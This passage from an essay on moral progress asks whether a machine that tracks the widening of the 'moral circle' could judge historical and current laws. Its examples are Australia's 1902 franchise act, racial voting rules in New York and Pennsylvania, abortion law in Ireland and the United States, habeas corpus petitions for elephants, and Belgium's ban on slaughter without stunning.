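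The next table uses the legal right to vote as a rough stand-in for weight. The figures for non-Aboriginal people are for the end of 1902 and come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Population*, a chapter of an early official yearbook. Those for Aboriginal people are estimates for 1901 from the Bureau's *Year Book Australia, 2005* (2005). A designer has to add the two sets of figures because official population totals left out Aboriginal people until 1971, as the Bureau's *Year Book Australia, 2004* (2004) explains. All the figures include children, and those for South Australia include the Northern Territory, which it then governed.

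| Group | Number | Share of population | Vote before the Act | Vote after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aboriginal men | 2,037,710 | 51.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Aboriginal women in New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and Tasmania | 1,580,875 | 39.8% | No | Yes |
| Non-Aboriginal women in South Australia and Western Australia | 264,494 | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Aboriginal people in New South Wales, Victoria, Tasmania and South Australia | 36,663 | 0.9% | Men in all four, women in South Australia | Only those already enrolled |
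| Aboriginal people in Queensland and Western Australia | 56,670 | 1.4% | Almost none | Almost none |

The Act also barred some of the about 60,000 residents who came from Asia, Africa or Polynesia, but the table simplifies this because the yearbook records birthplace, not race.

If the system lists only men and women as groups and relies on the official totals, the Act passes all three versions of the test. Men have the vote before and after the Act, and the share of women living in a state where they can vote in federal elections rises from 14 to 100 per cent, so one group gains and none loses. Counting Aboriginal people within these two groups hardly helps the system detect their exclusion. Excluding Aboriginal men lowers the figure for men as a whole by about one percentage point, a drop that a system allowing for errors in its data would probably ignore.

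If the designer sorts people by sex and race together, the Act is a mixed change, because white women gain the vote and Aboriginal men lose it. The no-loser version therefore can't determine whether the Act is progress. Neither can the counting version with the five groups in the table, because one group (women in four states) gains the vote and another (Aboriginal people in four states) loses it, so the number of groups with the vote stays at three.

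The total-weight version passes the Act however the designer sorts people, because about forty-three people gain for every one who loses. The ratio is so high partly because disease, dispossession and often brutal treatment had reduced the Aboriginal population to fewer than 100,000 by 1901. The lowest serious estimate of that population before the British arrived in 1788 is 315,000. Under this version, a group's exclusion therefore counts less against a law when more of its members have already died.

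The table also shows a weakness in the test that sorting can't fix. In Queensland, white women gained the vote and Aboriginal people had almost no votes to lose, so even the strictest version counts the Act as progress there. The test measures only changes, so it doesn't count the continued exclusion of Aboriginal people in Queensland, who were as badly off after the Act as before it.

Even in South Australia, a system that compared the electoral rolls of 1901 and 1903 might have missed the loss. Most Aboriginal people already on the rolls stayed on them for the time being. The Act took the vote from those who had not yet enrolled, including children who would turn twenty-one in later years, and their names were on neither roll.

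### New York in 1821 and Pennsylvania in 1838

New York's first constitution, of 1777, set property requirements for voters but no racial ones, so Black men who met them could vote. The convention of 1821 replaced these requirements. Under *The Second Constitution of New York, 1821*, a man could generally vote after a year in the state if he had paid tax or served in the militia, or after three years if he had worked on the public roads. But a "man of colour" had to have been a citizen for three years and own land worth $250 after debts, on which he had paid tax. Galie reports in *The 1821 Constitutional Convention and the Constitutionalization of Racial Discrimination* that in 1825 only 298 of nearly 6,000 free Black adults in the state met this requirement.

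Poorer men in New York gained the vote and richer men kept it, so a list that sorts men only by wealth shows an expansion. Adding race to the list shows that most Black men who could vote lost the right. The gap grew in 1826, when the state dropped the remaining tax and service rules for everyone "other than persons of color" (*Amendments to the New York State Constitution of 1821*). New Yorkers held three referendums on the $250 rule and, according to *The Quest for Black Voting Rights in New York State*, resisted equal access for nearly fifty years.

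In New York, widening the vote helped to produce the exclusion. Property rules had rested on the theory that a landowner was independent and had a stake in the community. The convention's dominant faction, the Bucktails, abandoned this theory for white men but still wanted to limit the Black vote, which tended to go to their Federalist opponents. Galie argues that without property as a general standard, they had to justify the difference by race and so denied that Black New Yorkers were their equals as human beings. As with Göring's decree, an AI system that learned from the extension of the vote to more white men would risk learning the prejudice too.

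It is unclear whether Pennsylvania's constitution of 1790 let Black men vote. It gave the vote to "every freeman" who had lived in the state for two years and paid tax. Smith (1998) writes in *The End of Black Voting Rights in Pennsylvania* that by 1837 nobody was sure whether this included Black men. Some did vote in Bucks County. In Philadelphia, a Quaker told Alexis de Tocqueville that Black men had the right in law but would be ill-treated if they appeared at the polls. The 1838 text, in the *Constitution of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, gave the vote to "every white freeman" after one year of residence, and Black men could not vote there again until 1870.

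If "freeman" had included Black men, the change of 1838 was mixed, because white newcomers could vote a year sooner but Black men lost the right to vote. If it had not, white newcomers gained and nobody lost a legal right, so adding the word "white" counts as part of an expansion. Listing the groups carefully does not settle which case holds, because the dispute is about what weight Black men had before the change.

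### Always using the finest grouping

An obvious fix for these cases is for the system to always use the finest grouping its data allow. This works for the Act of 1902 and for New York, where the groups that lost out become visible once the list combines race with sex or wealth. It also removes the temptation to choose a list that produces a convenient answer.

However, the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute added. Ten attributes, such as sex, race, land ownership and living in a city, produce 1,024 groups. Twenty-one produce more than two million, which is more than the 1.9 million people on Australia's electoral roll of 1903. Suppose that any reform has a 1 per cent chance of harming each group, independently of the others. About 96 in 100 reforms would harm no group if there were four groups, but only about one in 30,000 would if there were 1,024. Real losses are not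 independent of one another, so the exact figures mean little, but longer lists of groups will show more losers.

In the Australian debate, some people argued that even giving women the vote would cost other groups influence. William Sawers, who represented a country district, complained that rural voters would lose influence because more women lived in the cities than in the country. Other opponents expected wives to vote as their husbands told them, which would give a married man two votes and a bachelor one. Men as a whole also lost influence. The electoral roll grew from about a million voters in 1901 to 1.9 million in 1903, mostly because women joined it, so the voting share of each man already on it fell by almost half.

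If losing a share of influence counts as losing weight, the government's original bill, which included Aboriginal people, also has losers. Neither that bill nor the Act that excluded Aboriginal people would then get a verdict under the no-loser version, so the test could not distinguish O'Connor's bill from the law his opponents turned it into.

A designer could stop the list from growing by using only the categories that appear in the law. That would work for section 4, which names the people it bars, but not for the earlier laws of New South Wales and Victoria. Those laws barred anyone receiving charitable aid from the government, which excluded Aboriginal people living on missions without mentioning race.

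Even when a law names a category, someone has to decide who belongs to it. In 1905 Garran advised that the Act barred people of mainly Aboriginal ancestry but not "half-castes". Electoral officers then decided individual cases, largely by skin colour and their own opinion of the person's abilities. According to the Electoral Commission's history, they usually accepted people of Aboriginal descent only if those people lived like white people. A system that took its groups from the officers' records would therefore leave the people the officers had respected most out of the Aboriginal group.

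### Lost privilege and lost standing

Sawers's constituents and the Aboriginal people of South Australia both lost something in 1902, but only the second loss is a reason to call the Act regress. The test therefore has to distinguish losing a privilege from losing standing or weight, which happens to a group when others begin to discount interests that they would respect in anyone else. The abolition of slavery shows the difference most clearly. Slaveholders lost property and power, but they kept their standing as persons, because the law still protected their lives, homes and families as it protected anyone else's.

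A slaveholder then has a weight of 1 both before and after abolition, and the weight of the people he enslaved rises, so abolition passes the no-loser version of the test. But this result depends on deciding that a man's interests count fully when the law protects his body and his family but not his claim to own another person. A slaveholder would have said that counting his interests fully included protecting his property.

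Lawmakers in New York took that claim seriously. In 1777, delegates debated a recommendation that future legislatures end slavery in a way consistent with "the private property of individuals". The law of 1799 freed only children born after 4 July of that year, and it required sons to serve until they were twenty-eight and daughters until twenty-five, so owners kept decades of labour. A system that learned from this law what people were owed would conclude that the owners were owed something in return.

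A machine that sorted losses by the words people used at the time would make further errors. At the convention of 1821, a defender of racial exclusion described Black men as incapable of "exercising that privilege", meaning the vote. The machine would therefore classify Black men's votes as a privilege and the ownership of human beings as a right.

The machine could instead compare people's positions after the change. A white man in Sydney had less influence after 1902, but his vote counted the same as his wife's. An Aboriginal man who turned twenty-one in Adelaide in 1903 had no vote, although his white neighbours did. So the machine might treat a loss as a lost privilege if the person ends up level with everyone else, and as lost standing if he ends up below them. This rule correctly treats slaveholders as losing a privilege, since after abolition nobody may own anyone. But a dictator who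 abolishes elections also leaves his subjects level with one another, so the rule would treat their loss as a lost privilege too, when they have lost much more. To handle that case, the designer has to add a minimum that everyone is owed.

A more promising check is whether lawmakers apply their own reasons consistently. Supporters of the Australian exclusion often argued that Aboriginal people could not vote intelligently or would vote as their employers told them. James Ronald, a Labor member and Presbyterian minister, suggested an education test to admit those who were qualified, but nobody supported it. If competence had been the real concern, his proposal should have appealed to at least some of the majority. In 1961 a parliamentary committee reasoned similarly when it rejected literacy and financial tests for Aboriginal voters because other Australians faced no such tests. Abolition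 meets this standard of consistency, but New York's $250 rule does not.

A machine could do much of this work without a full theory of justice, but not all of it, because an openly racial rule can be consistent. Senator Alexander Matheson, who proposed the Australian exclusion, said that his objection to "the coloured races" was racial and that it made no difference to him whether they were subjects of the King. Finding fault with that reason requires recognizing that race has no bearing on whether someone should vote.

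The test also requires a judgment about which differences do matter. The Act barred everyone under twenty-one from voting, and the section that barred Aboriginal people also barred anyone of "unsound mind". Hardly anyone thinks an age limit denies children moral standing. Whether the bar on people of "unsound mind" denied them moral standing depends on what we owe a person who can't follow an election, and the electoral rolls provide no evidence about that.

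## Fetal personhood in Ireland and the United States

Hardly anyone now doubts that the Jewish Germans and Aboriginal Australians in the earlier cases had full moral standing, so a test that passed their exclusion gave the wrong result. But people disagree about whether a human fetus has moral standing. A law that protects fetuses brings a new group into the moral circle if they have moral standing, but otherwise it restricts pregnant women without bringing anyone in. People who agree that the circle should widen can therefore disagree about whether an abortion ban widens it.

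Ireland and the United States have moved in opposite directions. Irish voters removed the fetus's constitutional right to life in 2018, and the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

### Ireland, 1983 to 2018

Abortion was a crime in Ireland in 1983, under a British statute of 1861. Opponents of abortion wanted to prevent judges and legislators from lifting the ban, because they had seen the US Supreme Court establish a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* ten years earlier. They proposed the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution, which committed the state to defend "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother". On 7 September 1983, 66.9 per cent of voters approved it.

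The Irish state never gave the fetus a weight of 1 in practice, although the word "equal" suggests it. In 1992 the attorney general obtained an order to stop a fourteen-year-old girl, pregnant after a rape, from having an abortion in England. The Supreme Court lifted the order because she was at risk of suicide, and later that year voters guaranteed the freedom to travel abroad. Under a 2013 act, an unlawful abortion in Ireland carried up to fourteen years in prison, while murder carried a mandatory life sentence. In March 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the unborn had no constitutional rights except the right to life.

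The best-known death under the amendment was Savita Halappanavar's. She was a 31-year-old dentist, seventeen weeks pregnant, who entered University Hospital Galway in October 2012 with a miscarriage that doctors could not stop. She asked for an abortion, but the doctors refused while the fetus still had a heartbeat because they did not yet think her life was in danger. She died of sepsis a week after her admission. The health service's inquiry criticised the hospital for monitoring the infection poorly and for putting too much emphasis on waiting until the fetal heart stopped. Campaigners for repeal took the waiting as proof that the amendment endangered women. The amendment's defenders pointed to the missed infection and said Irish law already allowed doctors to save a woman's life.

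On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment, nearly the same share as had voted to adopt it. The legislature then allowed abortion on request up to twelve weeks, and after that only for a grave reason, such as a risk of serious harm to the woman's health or a condition likely to kill the fetus before birth or soon afterwards. The fetus therefore kept some legal protection after it lost its constitutional right. A value-tracking system that followed majorities would have changed its values in 1983 and changed them back in 2018 with equal confidence.

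### *Dobbs* and the Alabama embryos

In June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and returned the regulation of abortion to the states. It did not rule that a fetus is a person. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the ruling was not based on any view about when prenatal life acquires the rights people have after birth.

In December 2020 a hospital patient wandered into an unsecured fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, picked up several frozen embryos, and dropped them because they were cold enough to burn the skin. Three couples sued under an 1872 state law that lets parents seek damages for the wrongful death of a child. In *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, Justice Mitchell (2024) held for the Alabama Supreme Court that this law covers all unborn children, wherever they are. The Federalist Society,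 a conservative legal association, gives the vote as 7–2. Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, welcomed the ruling as a victory for life and for the rights of parents.

According to Mitchell, all the parties and judges agreed that an unborn child is a genetically unique human being whose life begins at fertilisation. The clinic argued only that an embryo outside a womb is not legally a "child". The parents replied that location is an arbitrary boundary. They said that under the clinic's reasoning, even a toddler who had grown to term in an artificial womb would have no protection, and they compared such treatment to discrimination by ancestry.

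The court left that argument open, but added that if the word "child" had been ambiguous, it would have had to read it to include the unborn. It relied on a clause that voters added to Alabama's constitution in 2018, which makes protecting the rights of the unborn child state policy. The clause works much like the expansion test, since judges must include rather than exclude when they are in doubt. But it can guide them only because voters had already decided whom to include.

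Clinics in Alabama stopped offering in vitro fertilisation (IVF) because the ruling exposed them to lawsuits (Chandler, 2024). Nineteen days after the ruling, the legislature gave providers and patients immunity, by 81 votes to 12 in the House and 29 to 1 in the Senate. The representative who carried the bill in the House had also sponsored the state's near-total abortion ban in 2019 (The 19th, 2024). The new law did not address the court's declaration on personhood (Schonert, 2024). A machine would therefore record a high weight for frozen embryos in Alabama if it read the ruling, and a much lower one if it read the statute.

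### The law in late 2026

As of November 2026, thirteen US states prohibit abortion with narrow exceptions, seven set a limit within the first eighteen weeks, and twenty-one set a later limit. Nine states and the District of Columbia set no limit. These figures come from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. All thirteen bans allow abortion to save the woman's life. Five also allow it in cases of rape, four of them only early in pregnancy.

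In that month's midterm elections, Missouri's voters rejected a proposed abortion ban, and Virginia and Nevada added abortion rights to their constitutions, but Idaho's voters kept their state's ban, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026).

Opponents of abortion also disagree about how much weight a fetus should have. Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026) describes a growing movement of "abortion abolitionists", who want the law to protect embryos exactly as it protects people. They would prosecute women who have abortions, and some would accept the death penalty. Eric Scheidler, who leads the Pro-Life Action League, answers that the state would then have to investigate every miscarriage as it would any other unexplained death,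 and that this would require a police state. Both sides would include the fetus in the moral circle, but they give it different weight, or at least draw different consequences from the same weight.

### What pregnant women lost

Pregnancy Justice, a group that supports abortion rights, counts criminal cases against women for their conduct during pregnancy. It found 210 in the year after *Dobbs*, then the highest total on record for a single year. Kansas Press Association reports that the count had reached 902 women and 955 charges in 23 states by the end of the third year. Of the charges, 876 were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment, mostly over drug use. Only thirteen allegations concerned getting, attempting or researching an abortion.

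It is unclear how many of these cases *Dobbs* caused. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2024) acknowledges that more than 1,800 cases were on record from 1973 to 2022, and that its researchers had more resources for finding new cases than earlier researchers did. Madalyn Wasilczuk, a law professor who works on the count, thinks *Dobbs* has made police and prosecutors more willing to treat miscarriages and stillbirths as crimes. Fetal personhood may explain more than *Dobbs* does. South Carolina, Oklahoma and Alabama account for 807 of the cases, and courts in all three have accepted some version of the idea, South Carolina's in 1997 and Alabama's in 2013.

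*What's Dobbs Got to Do with It?* (Bach, 2026) reports a total of 412 cases in the first two years. *Pregnancy as a Crime* (Pregnancy Justice, 2025) reports that information came from a medical setting in 264 of them. If women avoid doctors because they fear arrest, their fetuses are likely to be worse off too.

Enforcement has also been uneven. *A Cop Was Charged With Causing His Wife's Miscarriage* (Yurkanin, 2026) identified more than forty pregnant women whom police in one Alabama county arrested over fourteen years after positive drug tests. One spent nearly a year in prison, although she says her baby was born healthy. The courts treated the police officer in the title leniently. Concern for the fetus alone does not easily explain why prosecutors would pursue a mother's drug use harder than a husband's violence.

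Some women have had to wait for medical care, much as Halappanavar did. After Texas restricted abortion in September 2021, Nambiar and colleagues (*American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, 2022) followed twenty-eight women at two Dallas hospitals who developed severe complications at or before twenty-two weeks. The doctors waited until the woman's life was in immediate danger, which took nine days on average. Of these women, 57 per cent suffered serious harm to their health, compared with 33 per cent of women elsewhere who had ended similar pregnancies at once. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if doctors fear prosecution. Opponents of abortion reply, as they did in Ireland, that every ban allows doctors to save a woman's life and that hospitals have misread the law.

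Embryos have not always gained from these laws either. In 2022 Allison Mertzman and her wife, who lived in California, had nine frozen embryos in a clinic in Michigan. They asked the clinic to destroy the embryos because they worried about their liability if the embryos were damaged on the way through a state with a personhood law (Weinstock, 2026, *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns*). The number of abortions in the United States has also risen slightly since *Dobbs*, largely because pills have become easier to get. A machine that judged the moral weight of embryos and fetuses by what happens to them might not find that their moral weight had risen.

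### Whether a fetus has standing

Many opponents of abortion see themselves as completing the work of the abolitionists. In a 1983 essay, President Ronald Reagan compared *Roe* to the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. These opponents believe that people in every age have found some reason to exclude other human beings from protection, and that later generations have been ashamed of it. They think being small, dependent or still in the womb is no better a reason than race was. They borrow the form of Singer's argument against arbitrary boundaries, but Singer rejects their conclusion because he thinks the wrongness of killing depends on the victim's capacities.

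The American philosopher Don Marquis tried to make the case against abortion without appealing to religion or to membership of the human species. In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), he first asks why it is wrong to kill an adult, and answers that killing deprives the victim of a future of experiences, projects and enjoyments. A typical fetus has a future of the same kind, and a longer one, so he concludes that killing it is seriously wrong for the same reason. Marquis sets aside abortions after rape or to save the woman's life. He also denies that his argument condemns contraception, because before conception there is no particular individual who loses a future.

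Critics object that a fetus has no mental connection to the future it would lose. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* that death harms a being less when it has few psychological ties to its later self. On this view, a fetus that dies loses a great deal of life but has only a weak interest in keeping it. Marquis's supporters answer that a newborn has almost equally weak ties, and few people conclude that killing a newborn matters much less than killing an older person.

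Mary Anne Warren, another American philosopher, thinks that the usual argument against abortion confuses two meanings of "human". In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, from 1973, she accepts that a fetus is genetically human, but denies that this makes it a member of the moral community. To explain what would, she imagines a space traveller on an unknown planet who has to work out which of its creatures are persons. The traveller would look for consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. Warren does not require all five, but she argues that a being with none of them is not a person, and that an early fetus has none. She does not think the fetus's potential to become a person could outweigh the rights of a woman who already is one.

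Newborn babies also do poorly on Warren's criteria for personhood, which is a problem for her view. In a postscript, she accepted that killing a newborn is not strictly murder but argued that it is usually wrong, partly because other people want to care for the child. Many readers take that as a reason to reject her criteria.

More facts about fetal development would settle only part of this dispute. In 2022, Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before twenty-eight weeks. In 2020, Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann, who hold opposing views on abortion, had argued that pain might be possible from as early as twelve weeks. Marquis and Warren would still disagree even if the date were settled, because Marquis's argument does not depend on pain and Warren's criteria for personhood require considerably more than pain.

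### Standing and the use of another person's body

In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person from conception. She asks the reader to imagine being kidnapped and waking up connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease, because only the reader has the right blood type to save him. He will recover if they stay connected for nine months, but die if they are disconnected sooner. The violinist has full moral standing, yet Thomson expects most people to agree that the reader may disconnect him. She concludes that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, even if one needs it to survive.

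Thomson does not defend every abortion. She thinks it would be indecent for a woman in her seventh month to have one just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also thinks a woman may not insist on the death of a fetus that could survive outside her.

Under American law, as in Thomson's argument, an adult does not have to give the use of their body to keep another adult alive. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin donate marrow. The judge thought the cousin's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation, and McFall died soon afterwards. Pregnant women have not always had the same freedom to refuse. *Pregnancy Criminalization in the United States*, a 2026 article in a journal of psychiatry and law, lists court intervention against women who refuse care as one of its examples.

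Her critics reply that because the person connected to the violinist was kidnapped, the case resembles pregnancy from rape, not from voluntary sex. After voluntary sex, they argue, the woman shares responsibility for the fetus's need. They add that parents owe their children more than strangers owe one another, and that many abortions kill the fetus rather than just disconnect it. The first objection would explain why five of the American bans have rape exceptions. A fetus conceived in rape has the same standing as any other, but it might have a weaker claim on the woman's body.

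Thomson's argument matters for the expansion test because it implies that an abortion ban may be unjustified even if the fetus has full moral weight. If she is right, a ban gives the fetus a claim that no born person has and discounts the woman's interest in her own body, but if her critics are right, it only enforces what parents already owe their children. Assigning each party a moral weight between 0 and 1 does not distinguish between these views.

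### Two revolutions in opposite directions

Robert Baker's *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, which compares moral change with Kuhn's scientific revolutions, includes a history of abortion in which the direction of change reverses. In Baker's account, as McCullough summarises it, Americans tolerated abortion before quickening, when a woman first feels the fetus move, until the mid-nineteenth century. Then doctors campaigned to change morals and the law. In 1859 the American Medical Association adopted a report by Horatio Storer, who argued that life begins at conception. The doctors thought they were correcting an old error with better biology, since they now understood fetal development as continuous. Their campaign persuaded the public that early abortion was a form of homicide.

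Baker may make the earlier period sound too tolerant of early abortion. Medieval church manuals prescribed penance for it, though less than for later abortion. The doctors' motives were also mixed. Storer wanted to raise regular physicians above their competitors, and in an 1866 book he worried about whether the children of native-born Americans or of foreigners would populate the West. Opponents of abortion still admire him, and Mirus (2012), in *Horatio Storer and the Physicians’ Crusade against Abortion*, calls him "a strong voice of moral reason".

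In the twentieth century, feminists argued that women have a right to control their own bodies. Baker describes the result as a shift "from fetal rights to female rights" and classes it as a counterrevolution. But the feminists too saw the change as progress and thought it brought a neglected group into full moral consideration. Many doctors again supported reform, this time because illegal abortions were injuring and killing their patients.

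McCullough objects that Baker's account ends too soon. In 1992 the Supreme Court had already weakened *Roe* by allowing states to restrict abortion as long as they did not place an undue burden on women. *Dobbs* came three years after Baker's book, so American law has changed direction again.

Baker argues that the doctors' revolution made the humanity of the fetus the central question about abortion. A designer who drew up the list of groups in 1800 might therefore have left fetuses out because people did not usually think about abortion in those terms, not because anyone had weighed fetuses' claims and rejected them.

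### Running the test with and without the fetus

The figures below represent Ireland's 2018 repeal and the abortion law that followed. They are invented, like those for Germany. Each pregnant woman carries one fetus, and everyone else's weight stays the same.

| Group | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fetuses | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the list leaves out fetuses, total weight rises by 0.2 per pregnancy. If it includes them, the woman gains 0.2 but the fetus loses 0.6, so total weight falls by 0.4. The next table shows the verdict under each of the three versions, with the threshold for standing set at 0.5.

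| Version | Fetuses off the list | Fetuses on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | No change | Regress |
| Total-weight | Progress | Regress |
| No-loser | Progress | No verdict |

The total-weight version's verdict reverses completely when the fetus is added to the list, although the law, the society and the weights stay the same. For an American state that bans abortion, with the same weights in the opposite order, the verdict is regress without the fetus and progress with it. The verdicts on the doctors' revolution and the feminist one also swap when the designer changes the list.

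The no-loser version gives a more cautious result if fetuses are on the list, because it then reaches no verdict on the repeal. But this also depends on the list, since the repeal passes with no sign of doubt if fetuses are left off.

The repeal can still pass the test when fetuses are on the list. A designer could reasonably count all women of childbearing age as having gained, since any of them might need an abortion. Ireland has more than twenty such women for every pregnancy under way. If each woman gains 0.2, women gain more than 4 units for every 0.6 that a fetus loses, and the repeal again counts as progress by total weight. Another designer could enlarge the group that loses by adding frozen embryos, as Alabama's court would.

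A defender of the test might try to avoid the choice by listing every being that anyone has treated as mattering. The machine is supposed to record the weights a society gives, whether or not they are correct, and Irish law clearly gave fetuses some. But with that list, withdrawing standing from a being always counts against a change, even if the being never had a claim to it, so choosing the list would already settle the question against supporters of abortion rights. The essay *The Narrowing Circle* also makes the verdict on moral progress depend on whether a fetus is human. If it is, the essay argues, the millions of abortions each year would cancel centuries of supposed progress. If it is not, people have changed their minds about what is human, and the circle has not expanded at all.

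The opposite policy, listing only beings whose moral standing nobody disputes, favours supporters of abortion rights. It would also have failed in the American South of 1850, where it would have left out enslaved people, so the test could not have counted abolition as a gain for them.

The designer therefore has to decide whether a fetus belongs on the list before running the test, but this is the question the two sides dispute. A designer who could decide between Marquis and Warren would already have done most of the work the test was meant to make unnecessary, and would still need an answer to Thomson. If the designer settles the question by default, for example by taking the groups from a census, the system will have a position on abortion built into it that no one has argued for, and will report the result as a measurement.

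## Animal protection today: elephants, ritual slaughter and cow protection

Opponents of abortion have asked American judges to treat an embryo as a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal rights organisation, has asked them to do the same for chimpanzees and elephants, but has not won a case so far. Many people think an embryo does not matter morally, but hardly anyone thinks that of an elephant. The judges in the elephant cases mostly agree that elephants deserve care, but disagree about whether an elephant can have a right to liberty.

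### Elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project relies on habeas corpus, a centuries-old procedure that requires a jailer to justify a detention before a judge. In 2018 it filed a petition for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about forty years. It argued that elephants are autonomous and self-aware, and that Happy therefore had a right to bodily liberty. It did not accuse the zoo of breaking any welfare law. It asked for Happy to be moved to a sanctuary rather than simply released.

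In June 2022 New York's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two. In the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this was irrelevant, because human beings have a right to liberty because they are human and do not have to pass a test of autonomy first. She added that legal persons can generally bear duties, which no elephant can, and that habeas corpus leads to release, whereas Happy would only have moved from one enclosure to another. She also worried that if autonomy were enough, judges would soon have to consider dogs, pigs and chickens, and farmers, pet owners and laboratories would have to defend themselves in court. She thought such a change was for the legislature to make.

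Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that judges had often granted the writ to people who had few legal rights or none. In 1772 Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's own high court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whose owner had brought them through the state. Wilson recalled that in 1906 the Bronx Zoo had exhibited a Mbuti man, Ota Benga, in its monkey house. He rejected the argument that rights depend on the ability to bear duties, because children and profoundly disabled adults have rights but cannot bear duties. Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, found the majority's reasoning circular because it amounted to saying that humans have the right because they are human.

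DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people and with abused women and children odious. Both dissenters answered that they were describing the history of the writ, not equating anyone with an elephant. Her better objection was that Wilson, in limiting the right, seemed to rely on intelligence to separate elephants from ants, yet would never allow an intelligence test for human beings.

Judges elsewhere have sided with the New York majority. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices ruled against five elderly African elephants. The trial judge had acknowledged that, if the Project's evidence was true, the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The justices held that this did not matter. Colorado's habeas corpus statute covers any "person", and they reasoned that legislators who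 wanted to include animals would have said so plainly.

In Michigan, the Project filed a petition for seven chimpanzees. The state's Court of Appeals rejected it in October 2025, partly because chimpanzees cannot give up some of their freedom in return for society's protection, as parties to a social contract do. According to CBS News, the judges also refused to make an exception for intelligent animals because they thought it would have "no natural stopping point". In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), the Michigan Supreme Court left that ruling in place without hearing the case. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She retold the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee caged at a biomedical facility, who knew some sign language and signed "key out" when a researcher asked his name. She also cited Singer's *The Expanding Circle* and objected that the social contract argument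 would exclude humans too young or too ill to make decisions for themselves.

Pennsylvania's judges were blunter in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026). They rejected a petition for five elephants on the ground that the animals are "chattels", or movable property, and have no right to the writ of habeas corpus. In Hawaii, a majority on the appeals court reasoned that lawmakers and judges have always treated "person" and "animal" as separate categories, according to Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026). The state's Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and heard the case of two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai, on 9 November 2026, in a session described in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026). The Project asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for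 a hearing on their release. A lawyer for the city replied that this would fundamentally alter animal welfare law, as blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026) reports. By early December the justices had not ruled.

An AI that inferred moral weights from the wording of these decisions would give the same animal different weights. DiFiore wrote that animals are sentient beings, not the equivalent of things, and that New York has many laws to protect them, while Kunselman wrote as though an elephant were an object. Yet both refused the same request, and neither decision changed how any zoo keeps its elephants.

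A court victory for the elephants Mari and Vaigai in Hawaii would barely affect the result of the expansion test. The counting version would show no change, because people already care about the elephants' suffering for its own sake, which gives them some moral standing. Total weight would rise slightly. The ruling would also pass the no-loser version, as long as the zoo's loss of two elephants counted as a lost privilege. Animal protection is harder to judge when the burden falls on a minority group.

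### Slaughter without stunning in Belgium

European Union law generally requires slaughterers to stun animals before killing them. It exempts religious slaughter, but lets member states adopt stricter rules. In 2019 two of Belgium's three regions, Flanders and Wallonia, stopped allowing slaughter without stunning, while Brussels kept the exemption. In Flanders a religious slaughterer may use reversible stunning, usually an electric shock from which the animal would recover if nobody cut its throat. Because this method did not yet work well on cattle, the Flemish decree let slaughterers stun them immediately after the cut.

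The case for the bans is that a conscious animal can feel the cut and what follows. In 2004 the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU, concluded that sheep can remain conscious for up to twenty seconds after the cut and cattle for up to two minutes. In 2009 researchers at Massey University in New Zealand cut the throats of lightly anaesthetised calves and recorded brain activity of the kind that painful injuries produce. Supporters of the bans conclude that stunning spares animals suffering and still leaves most of the religious rite intact.

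Jewish law requires the animal to be healthy and uninjured when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and most rabbinical authorities regard stunning as an injury. The slaughterer trains for years, checks the blade for nicks, and makes a single uninterrupted cut. Defenders of the practice argue that such a sharp blade causes little pain, that the sudden drop in blood pressure quickly makes the animal unconscious, and that studies of careless slaughter are weak evidence about slaughter done properly.

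Muslim authorities disagree about whether animals may be stunned before slaughter. Many accept reversible stunning, and New Zealand exports large amounts of halal meat from stunned sheep. Others reject it because the shock kills some animals before the cut, and Muslims may not eat an animal that has died this way.

Many Jews and Muslims also object that governments single them out while tolerating other practices that harm animals. Stunning often fails in ordinary slaughterhouses, and the carbon dioxide that many of them use on pigs causes distress before the pigs lose consciousness. Hunters shoot animals without stunning them. Jews and Muslims can still import meat from animals slaughtered without stunning, but it may cost more, and the supply depends on other countries not adopting the same ban.

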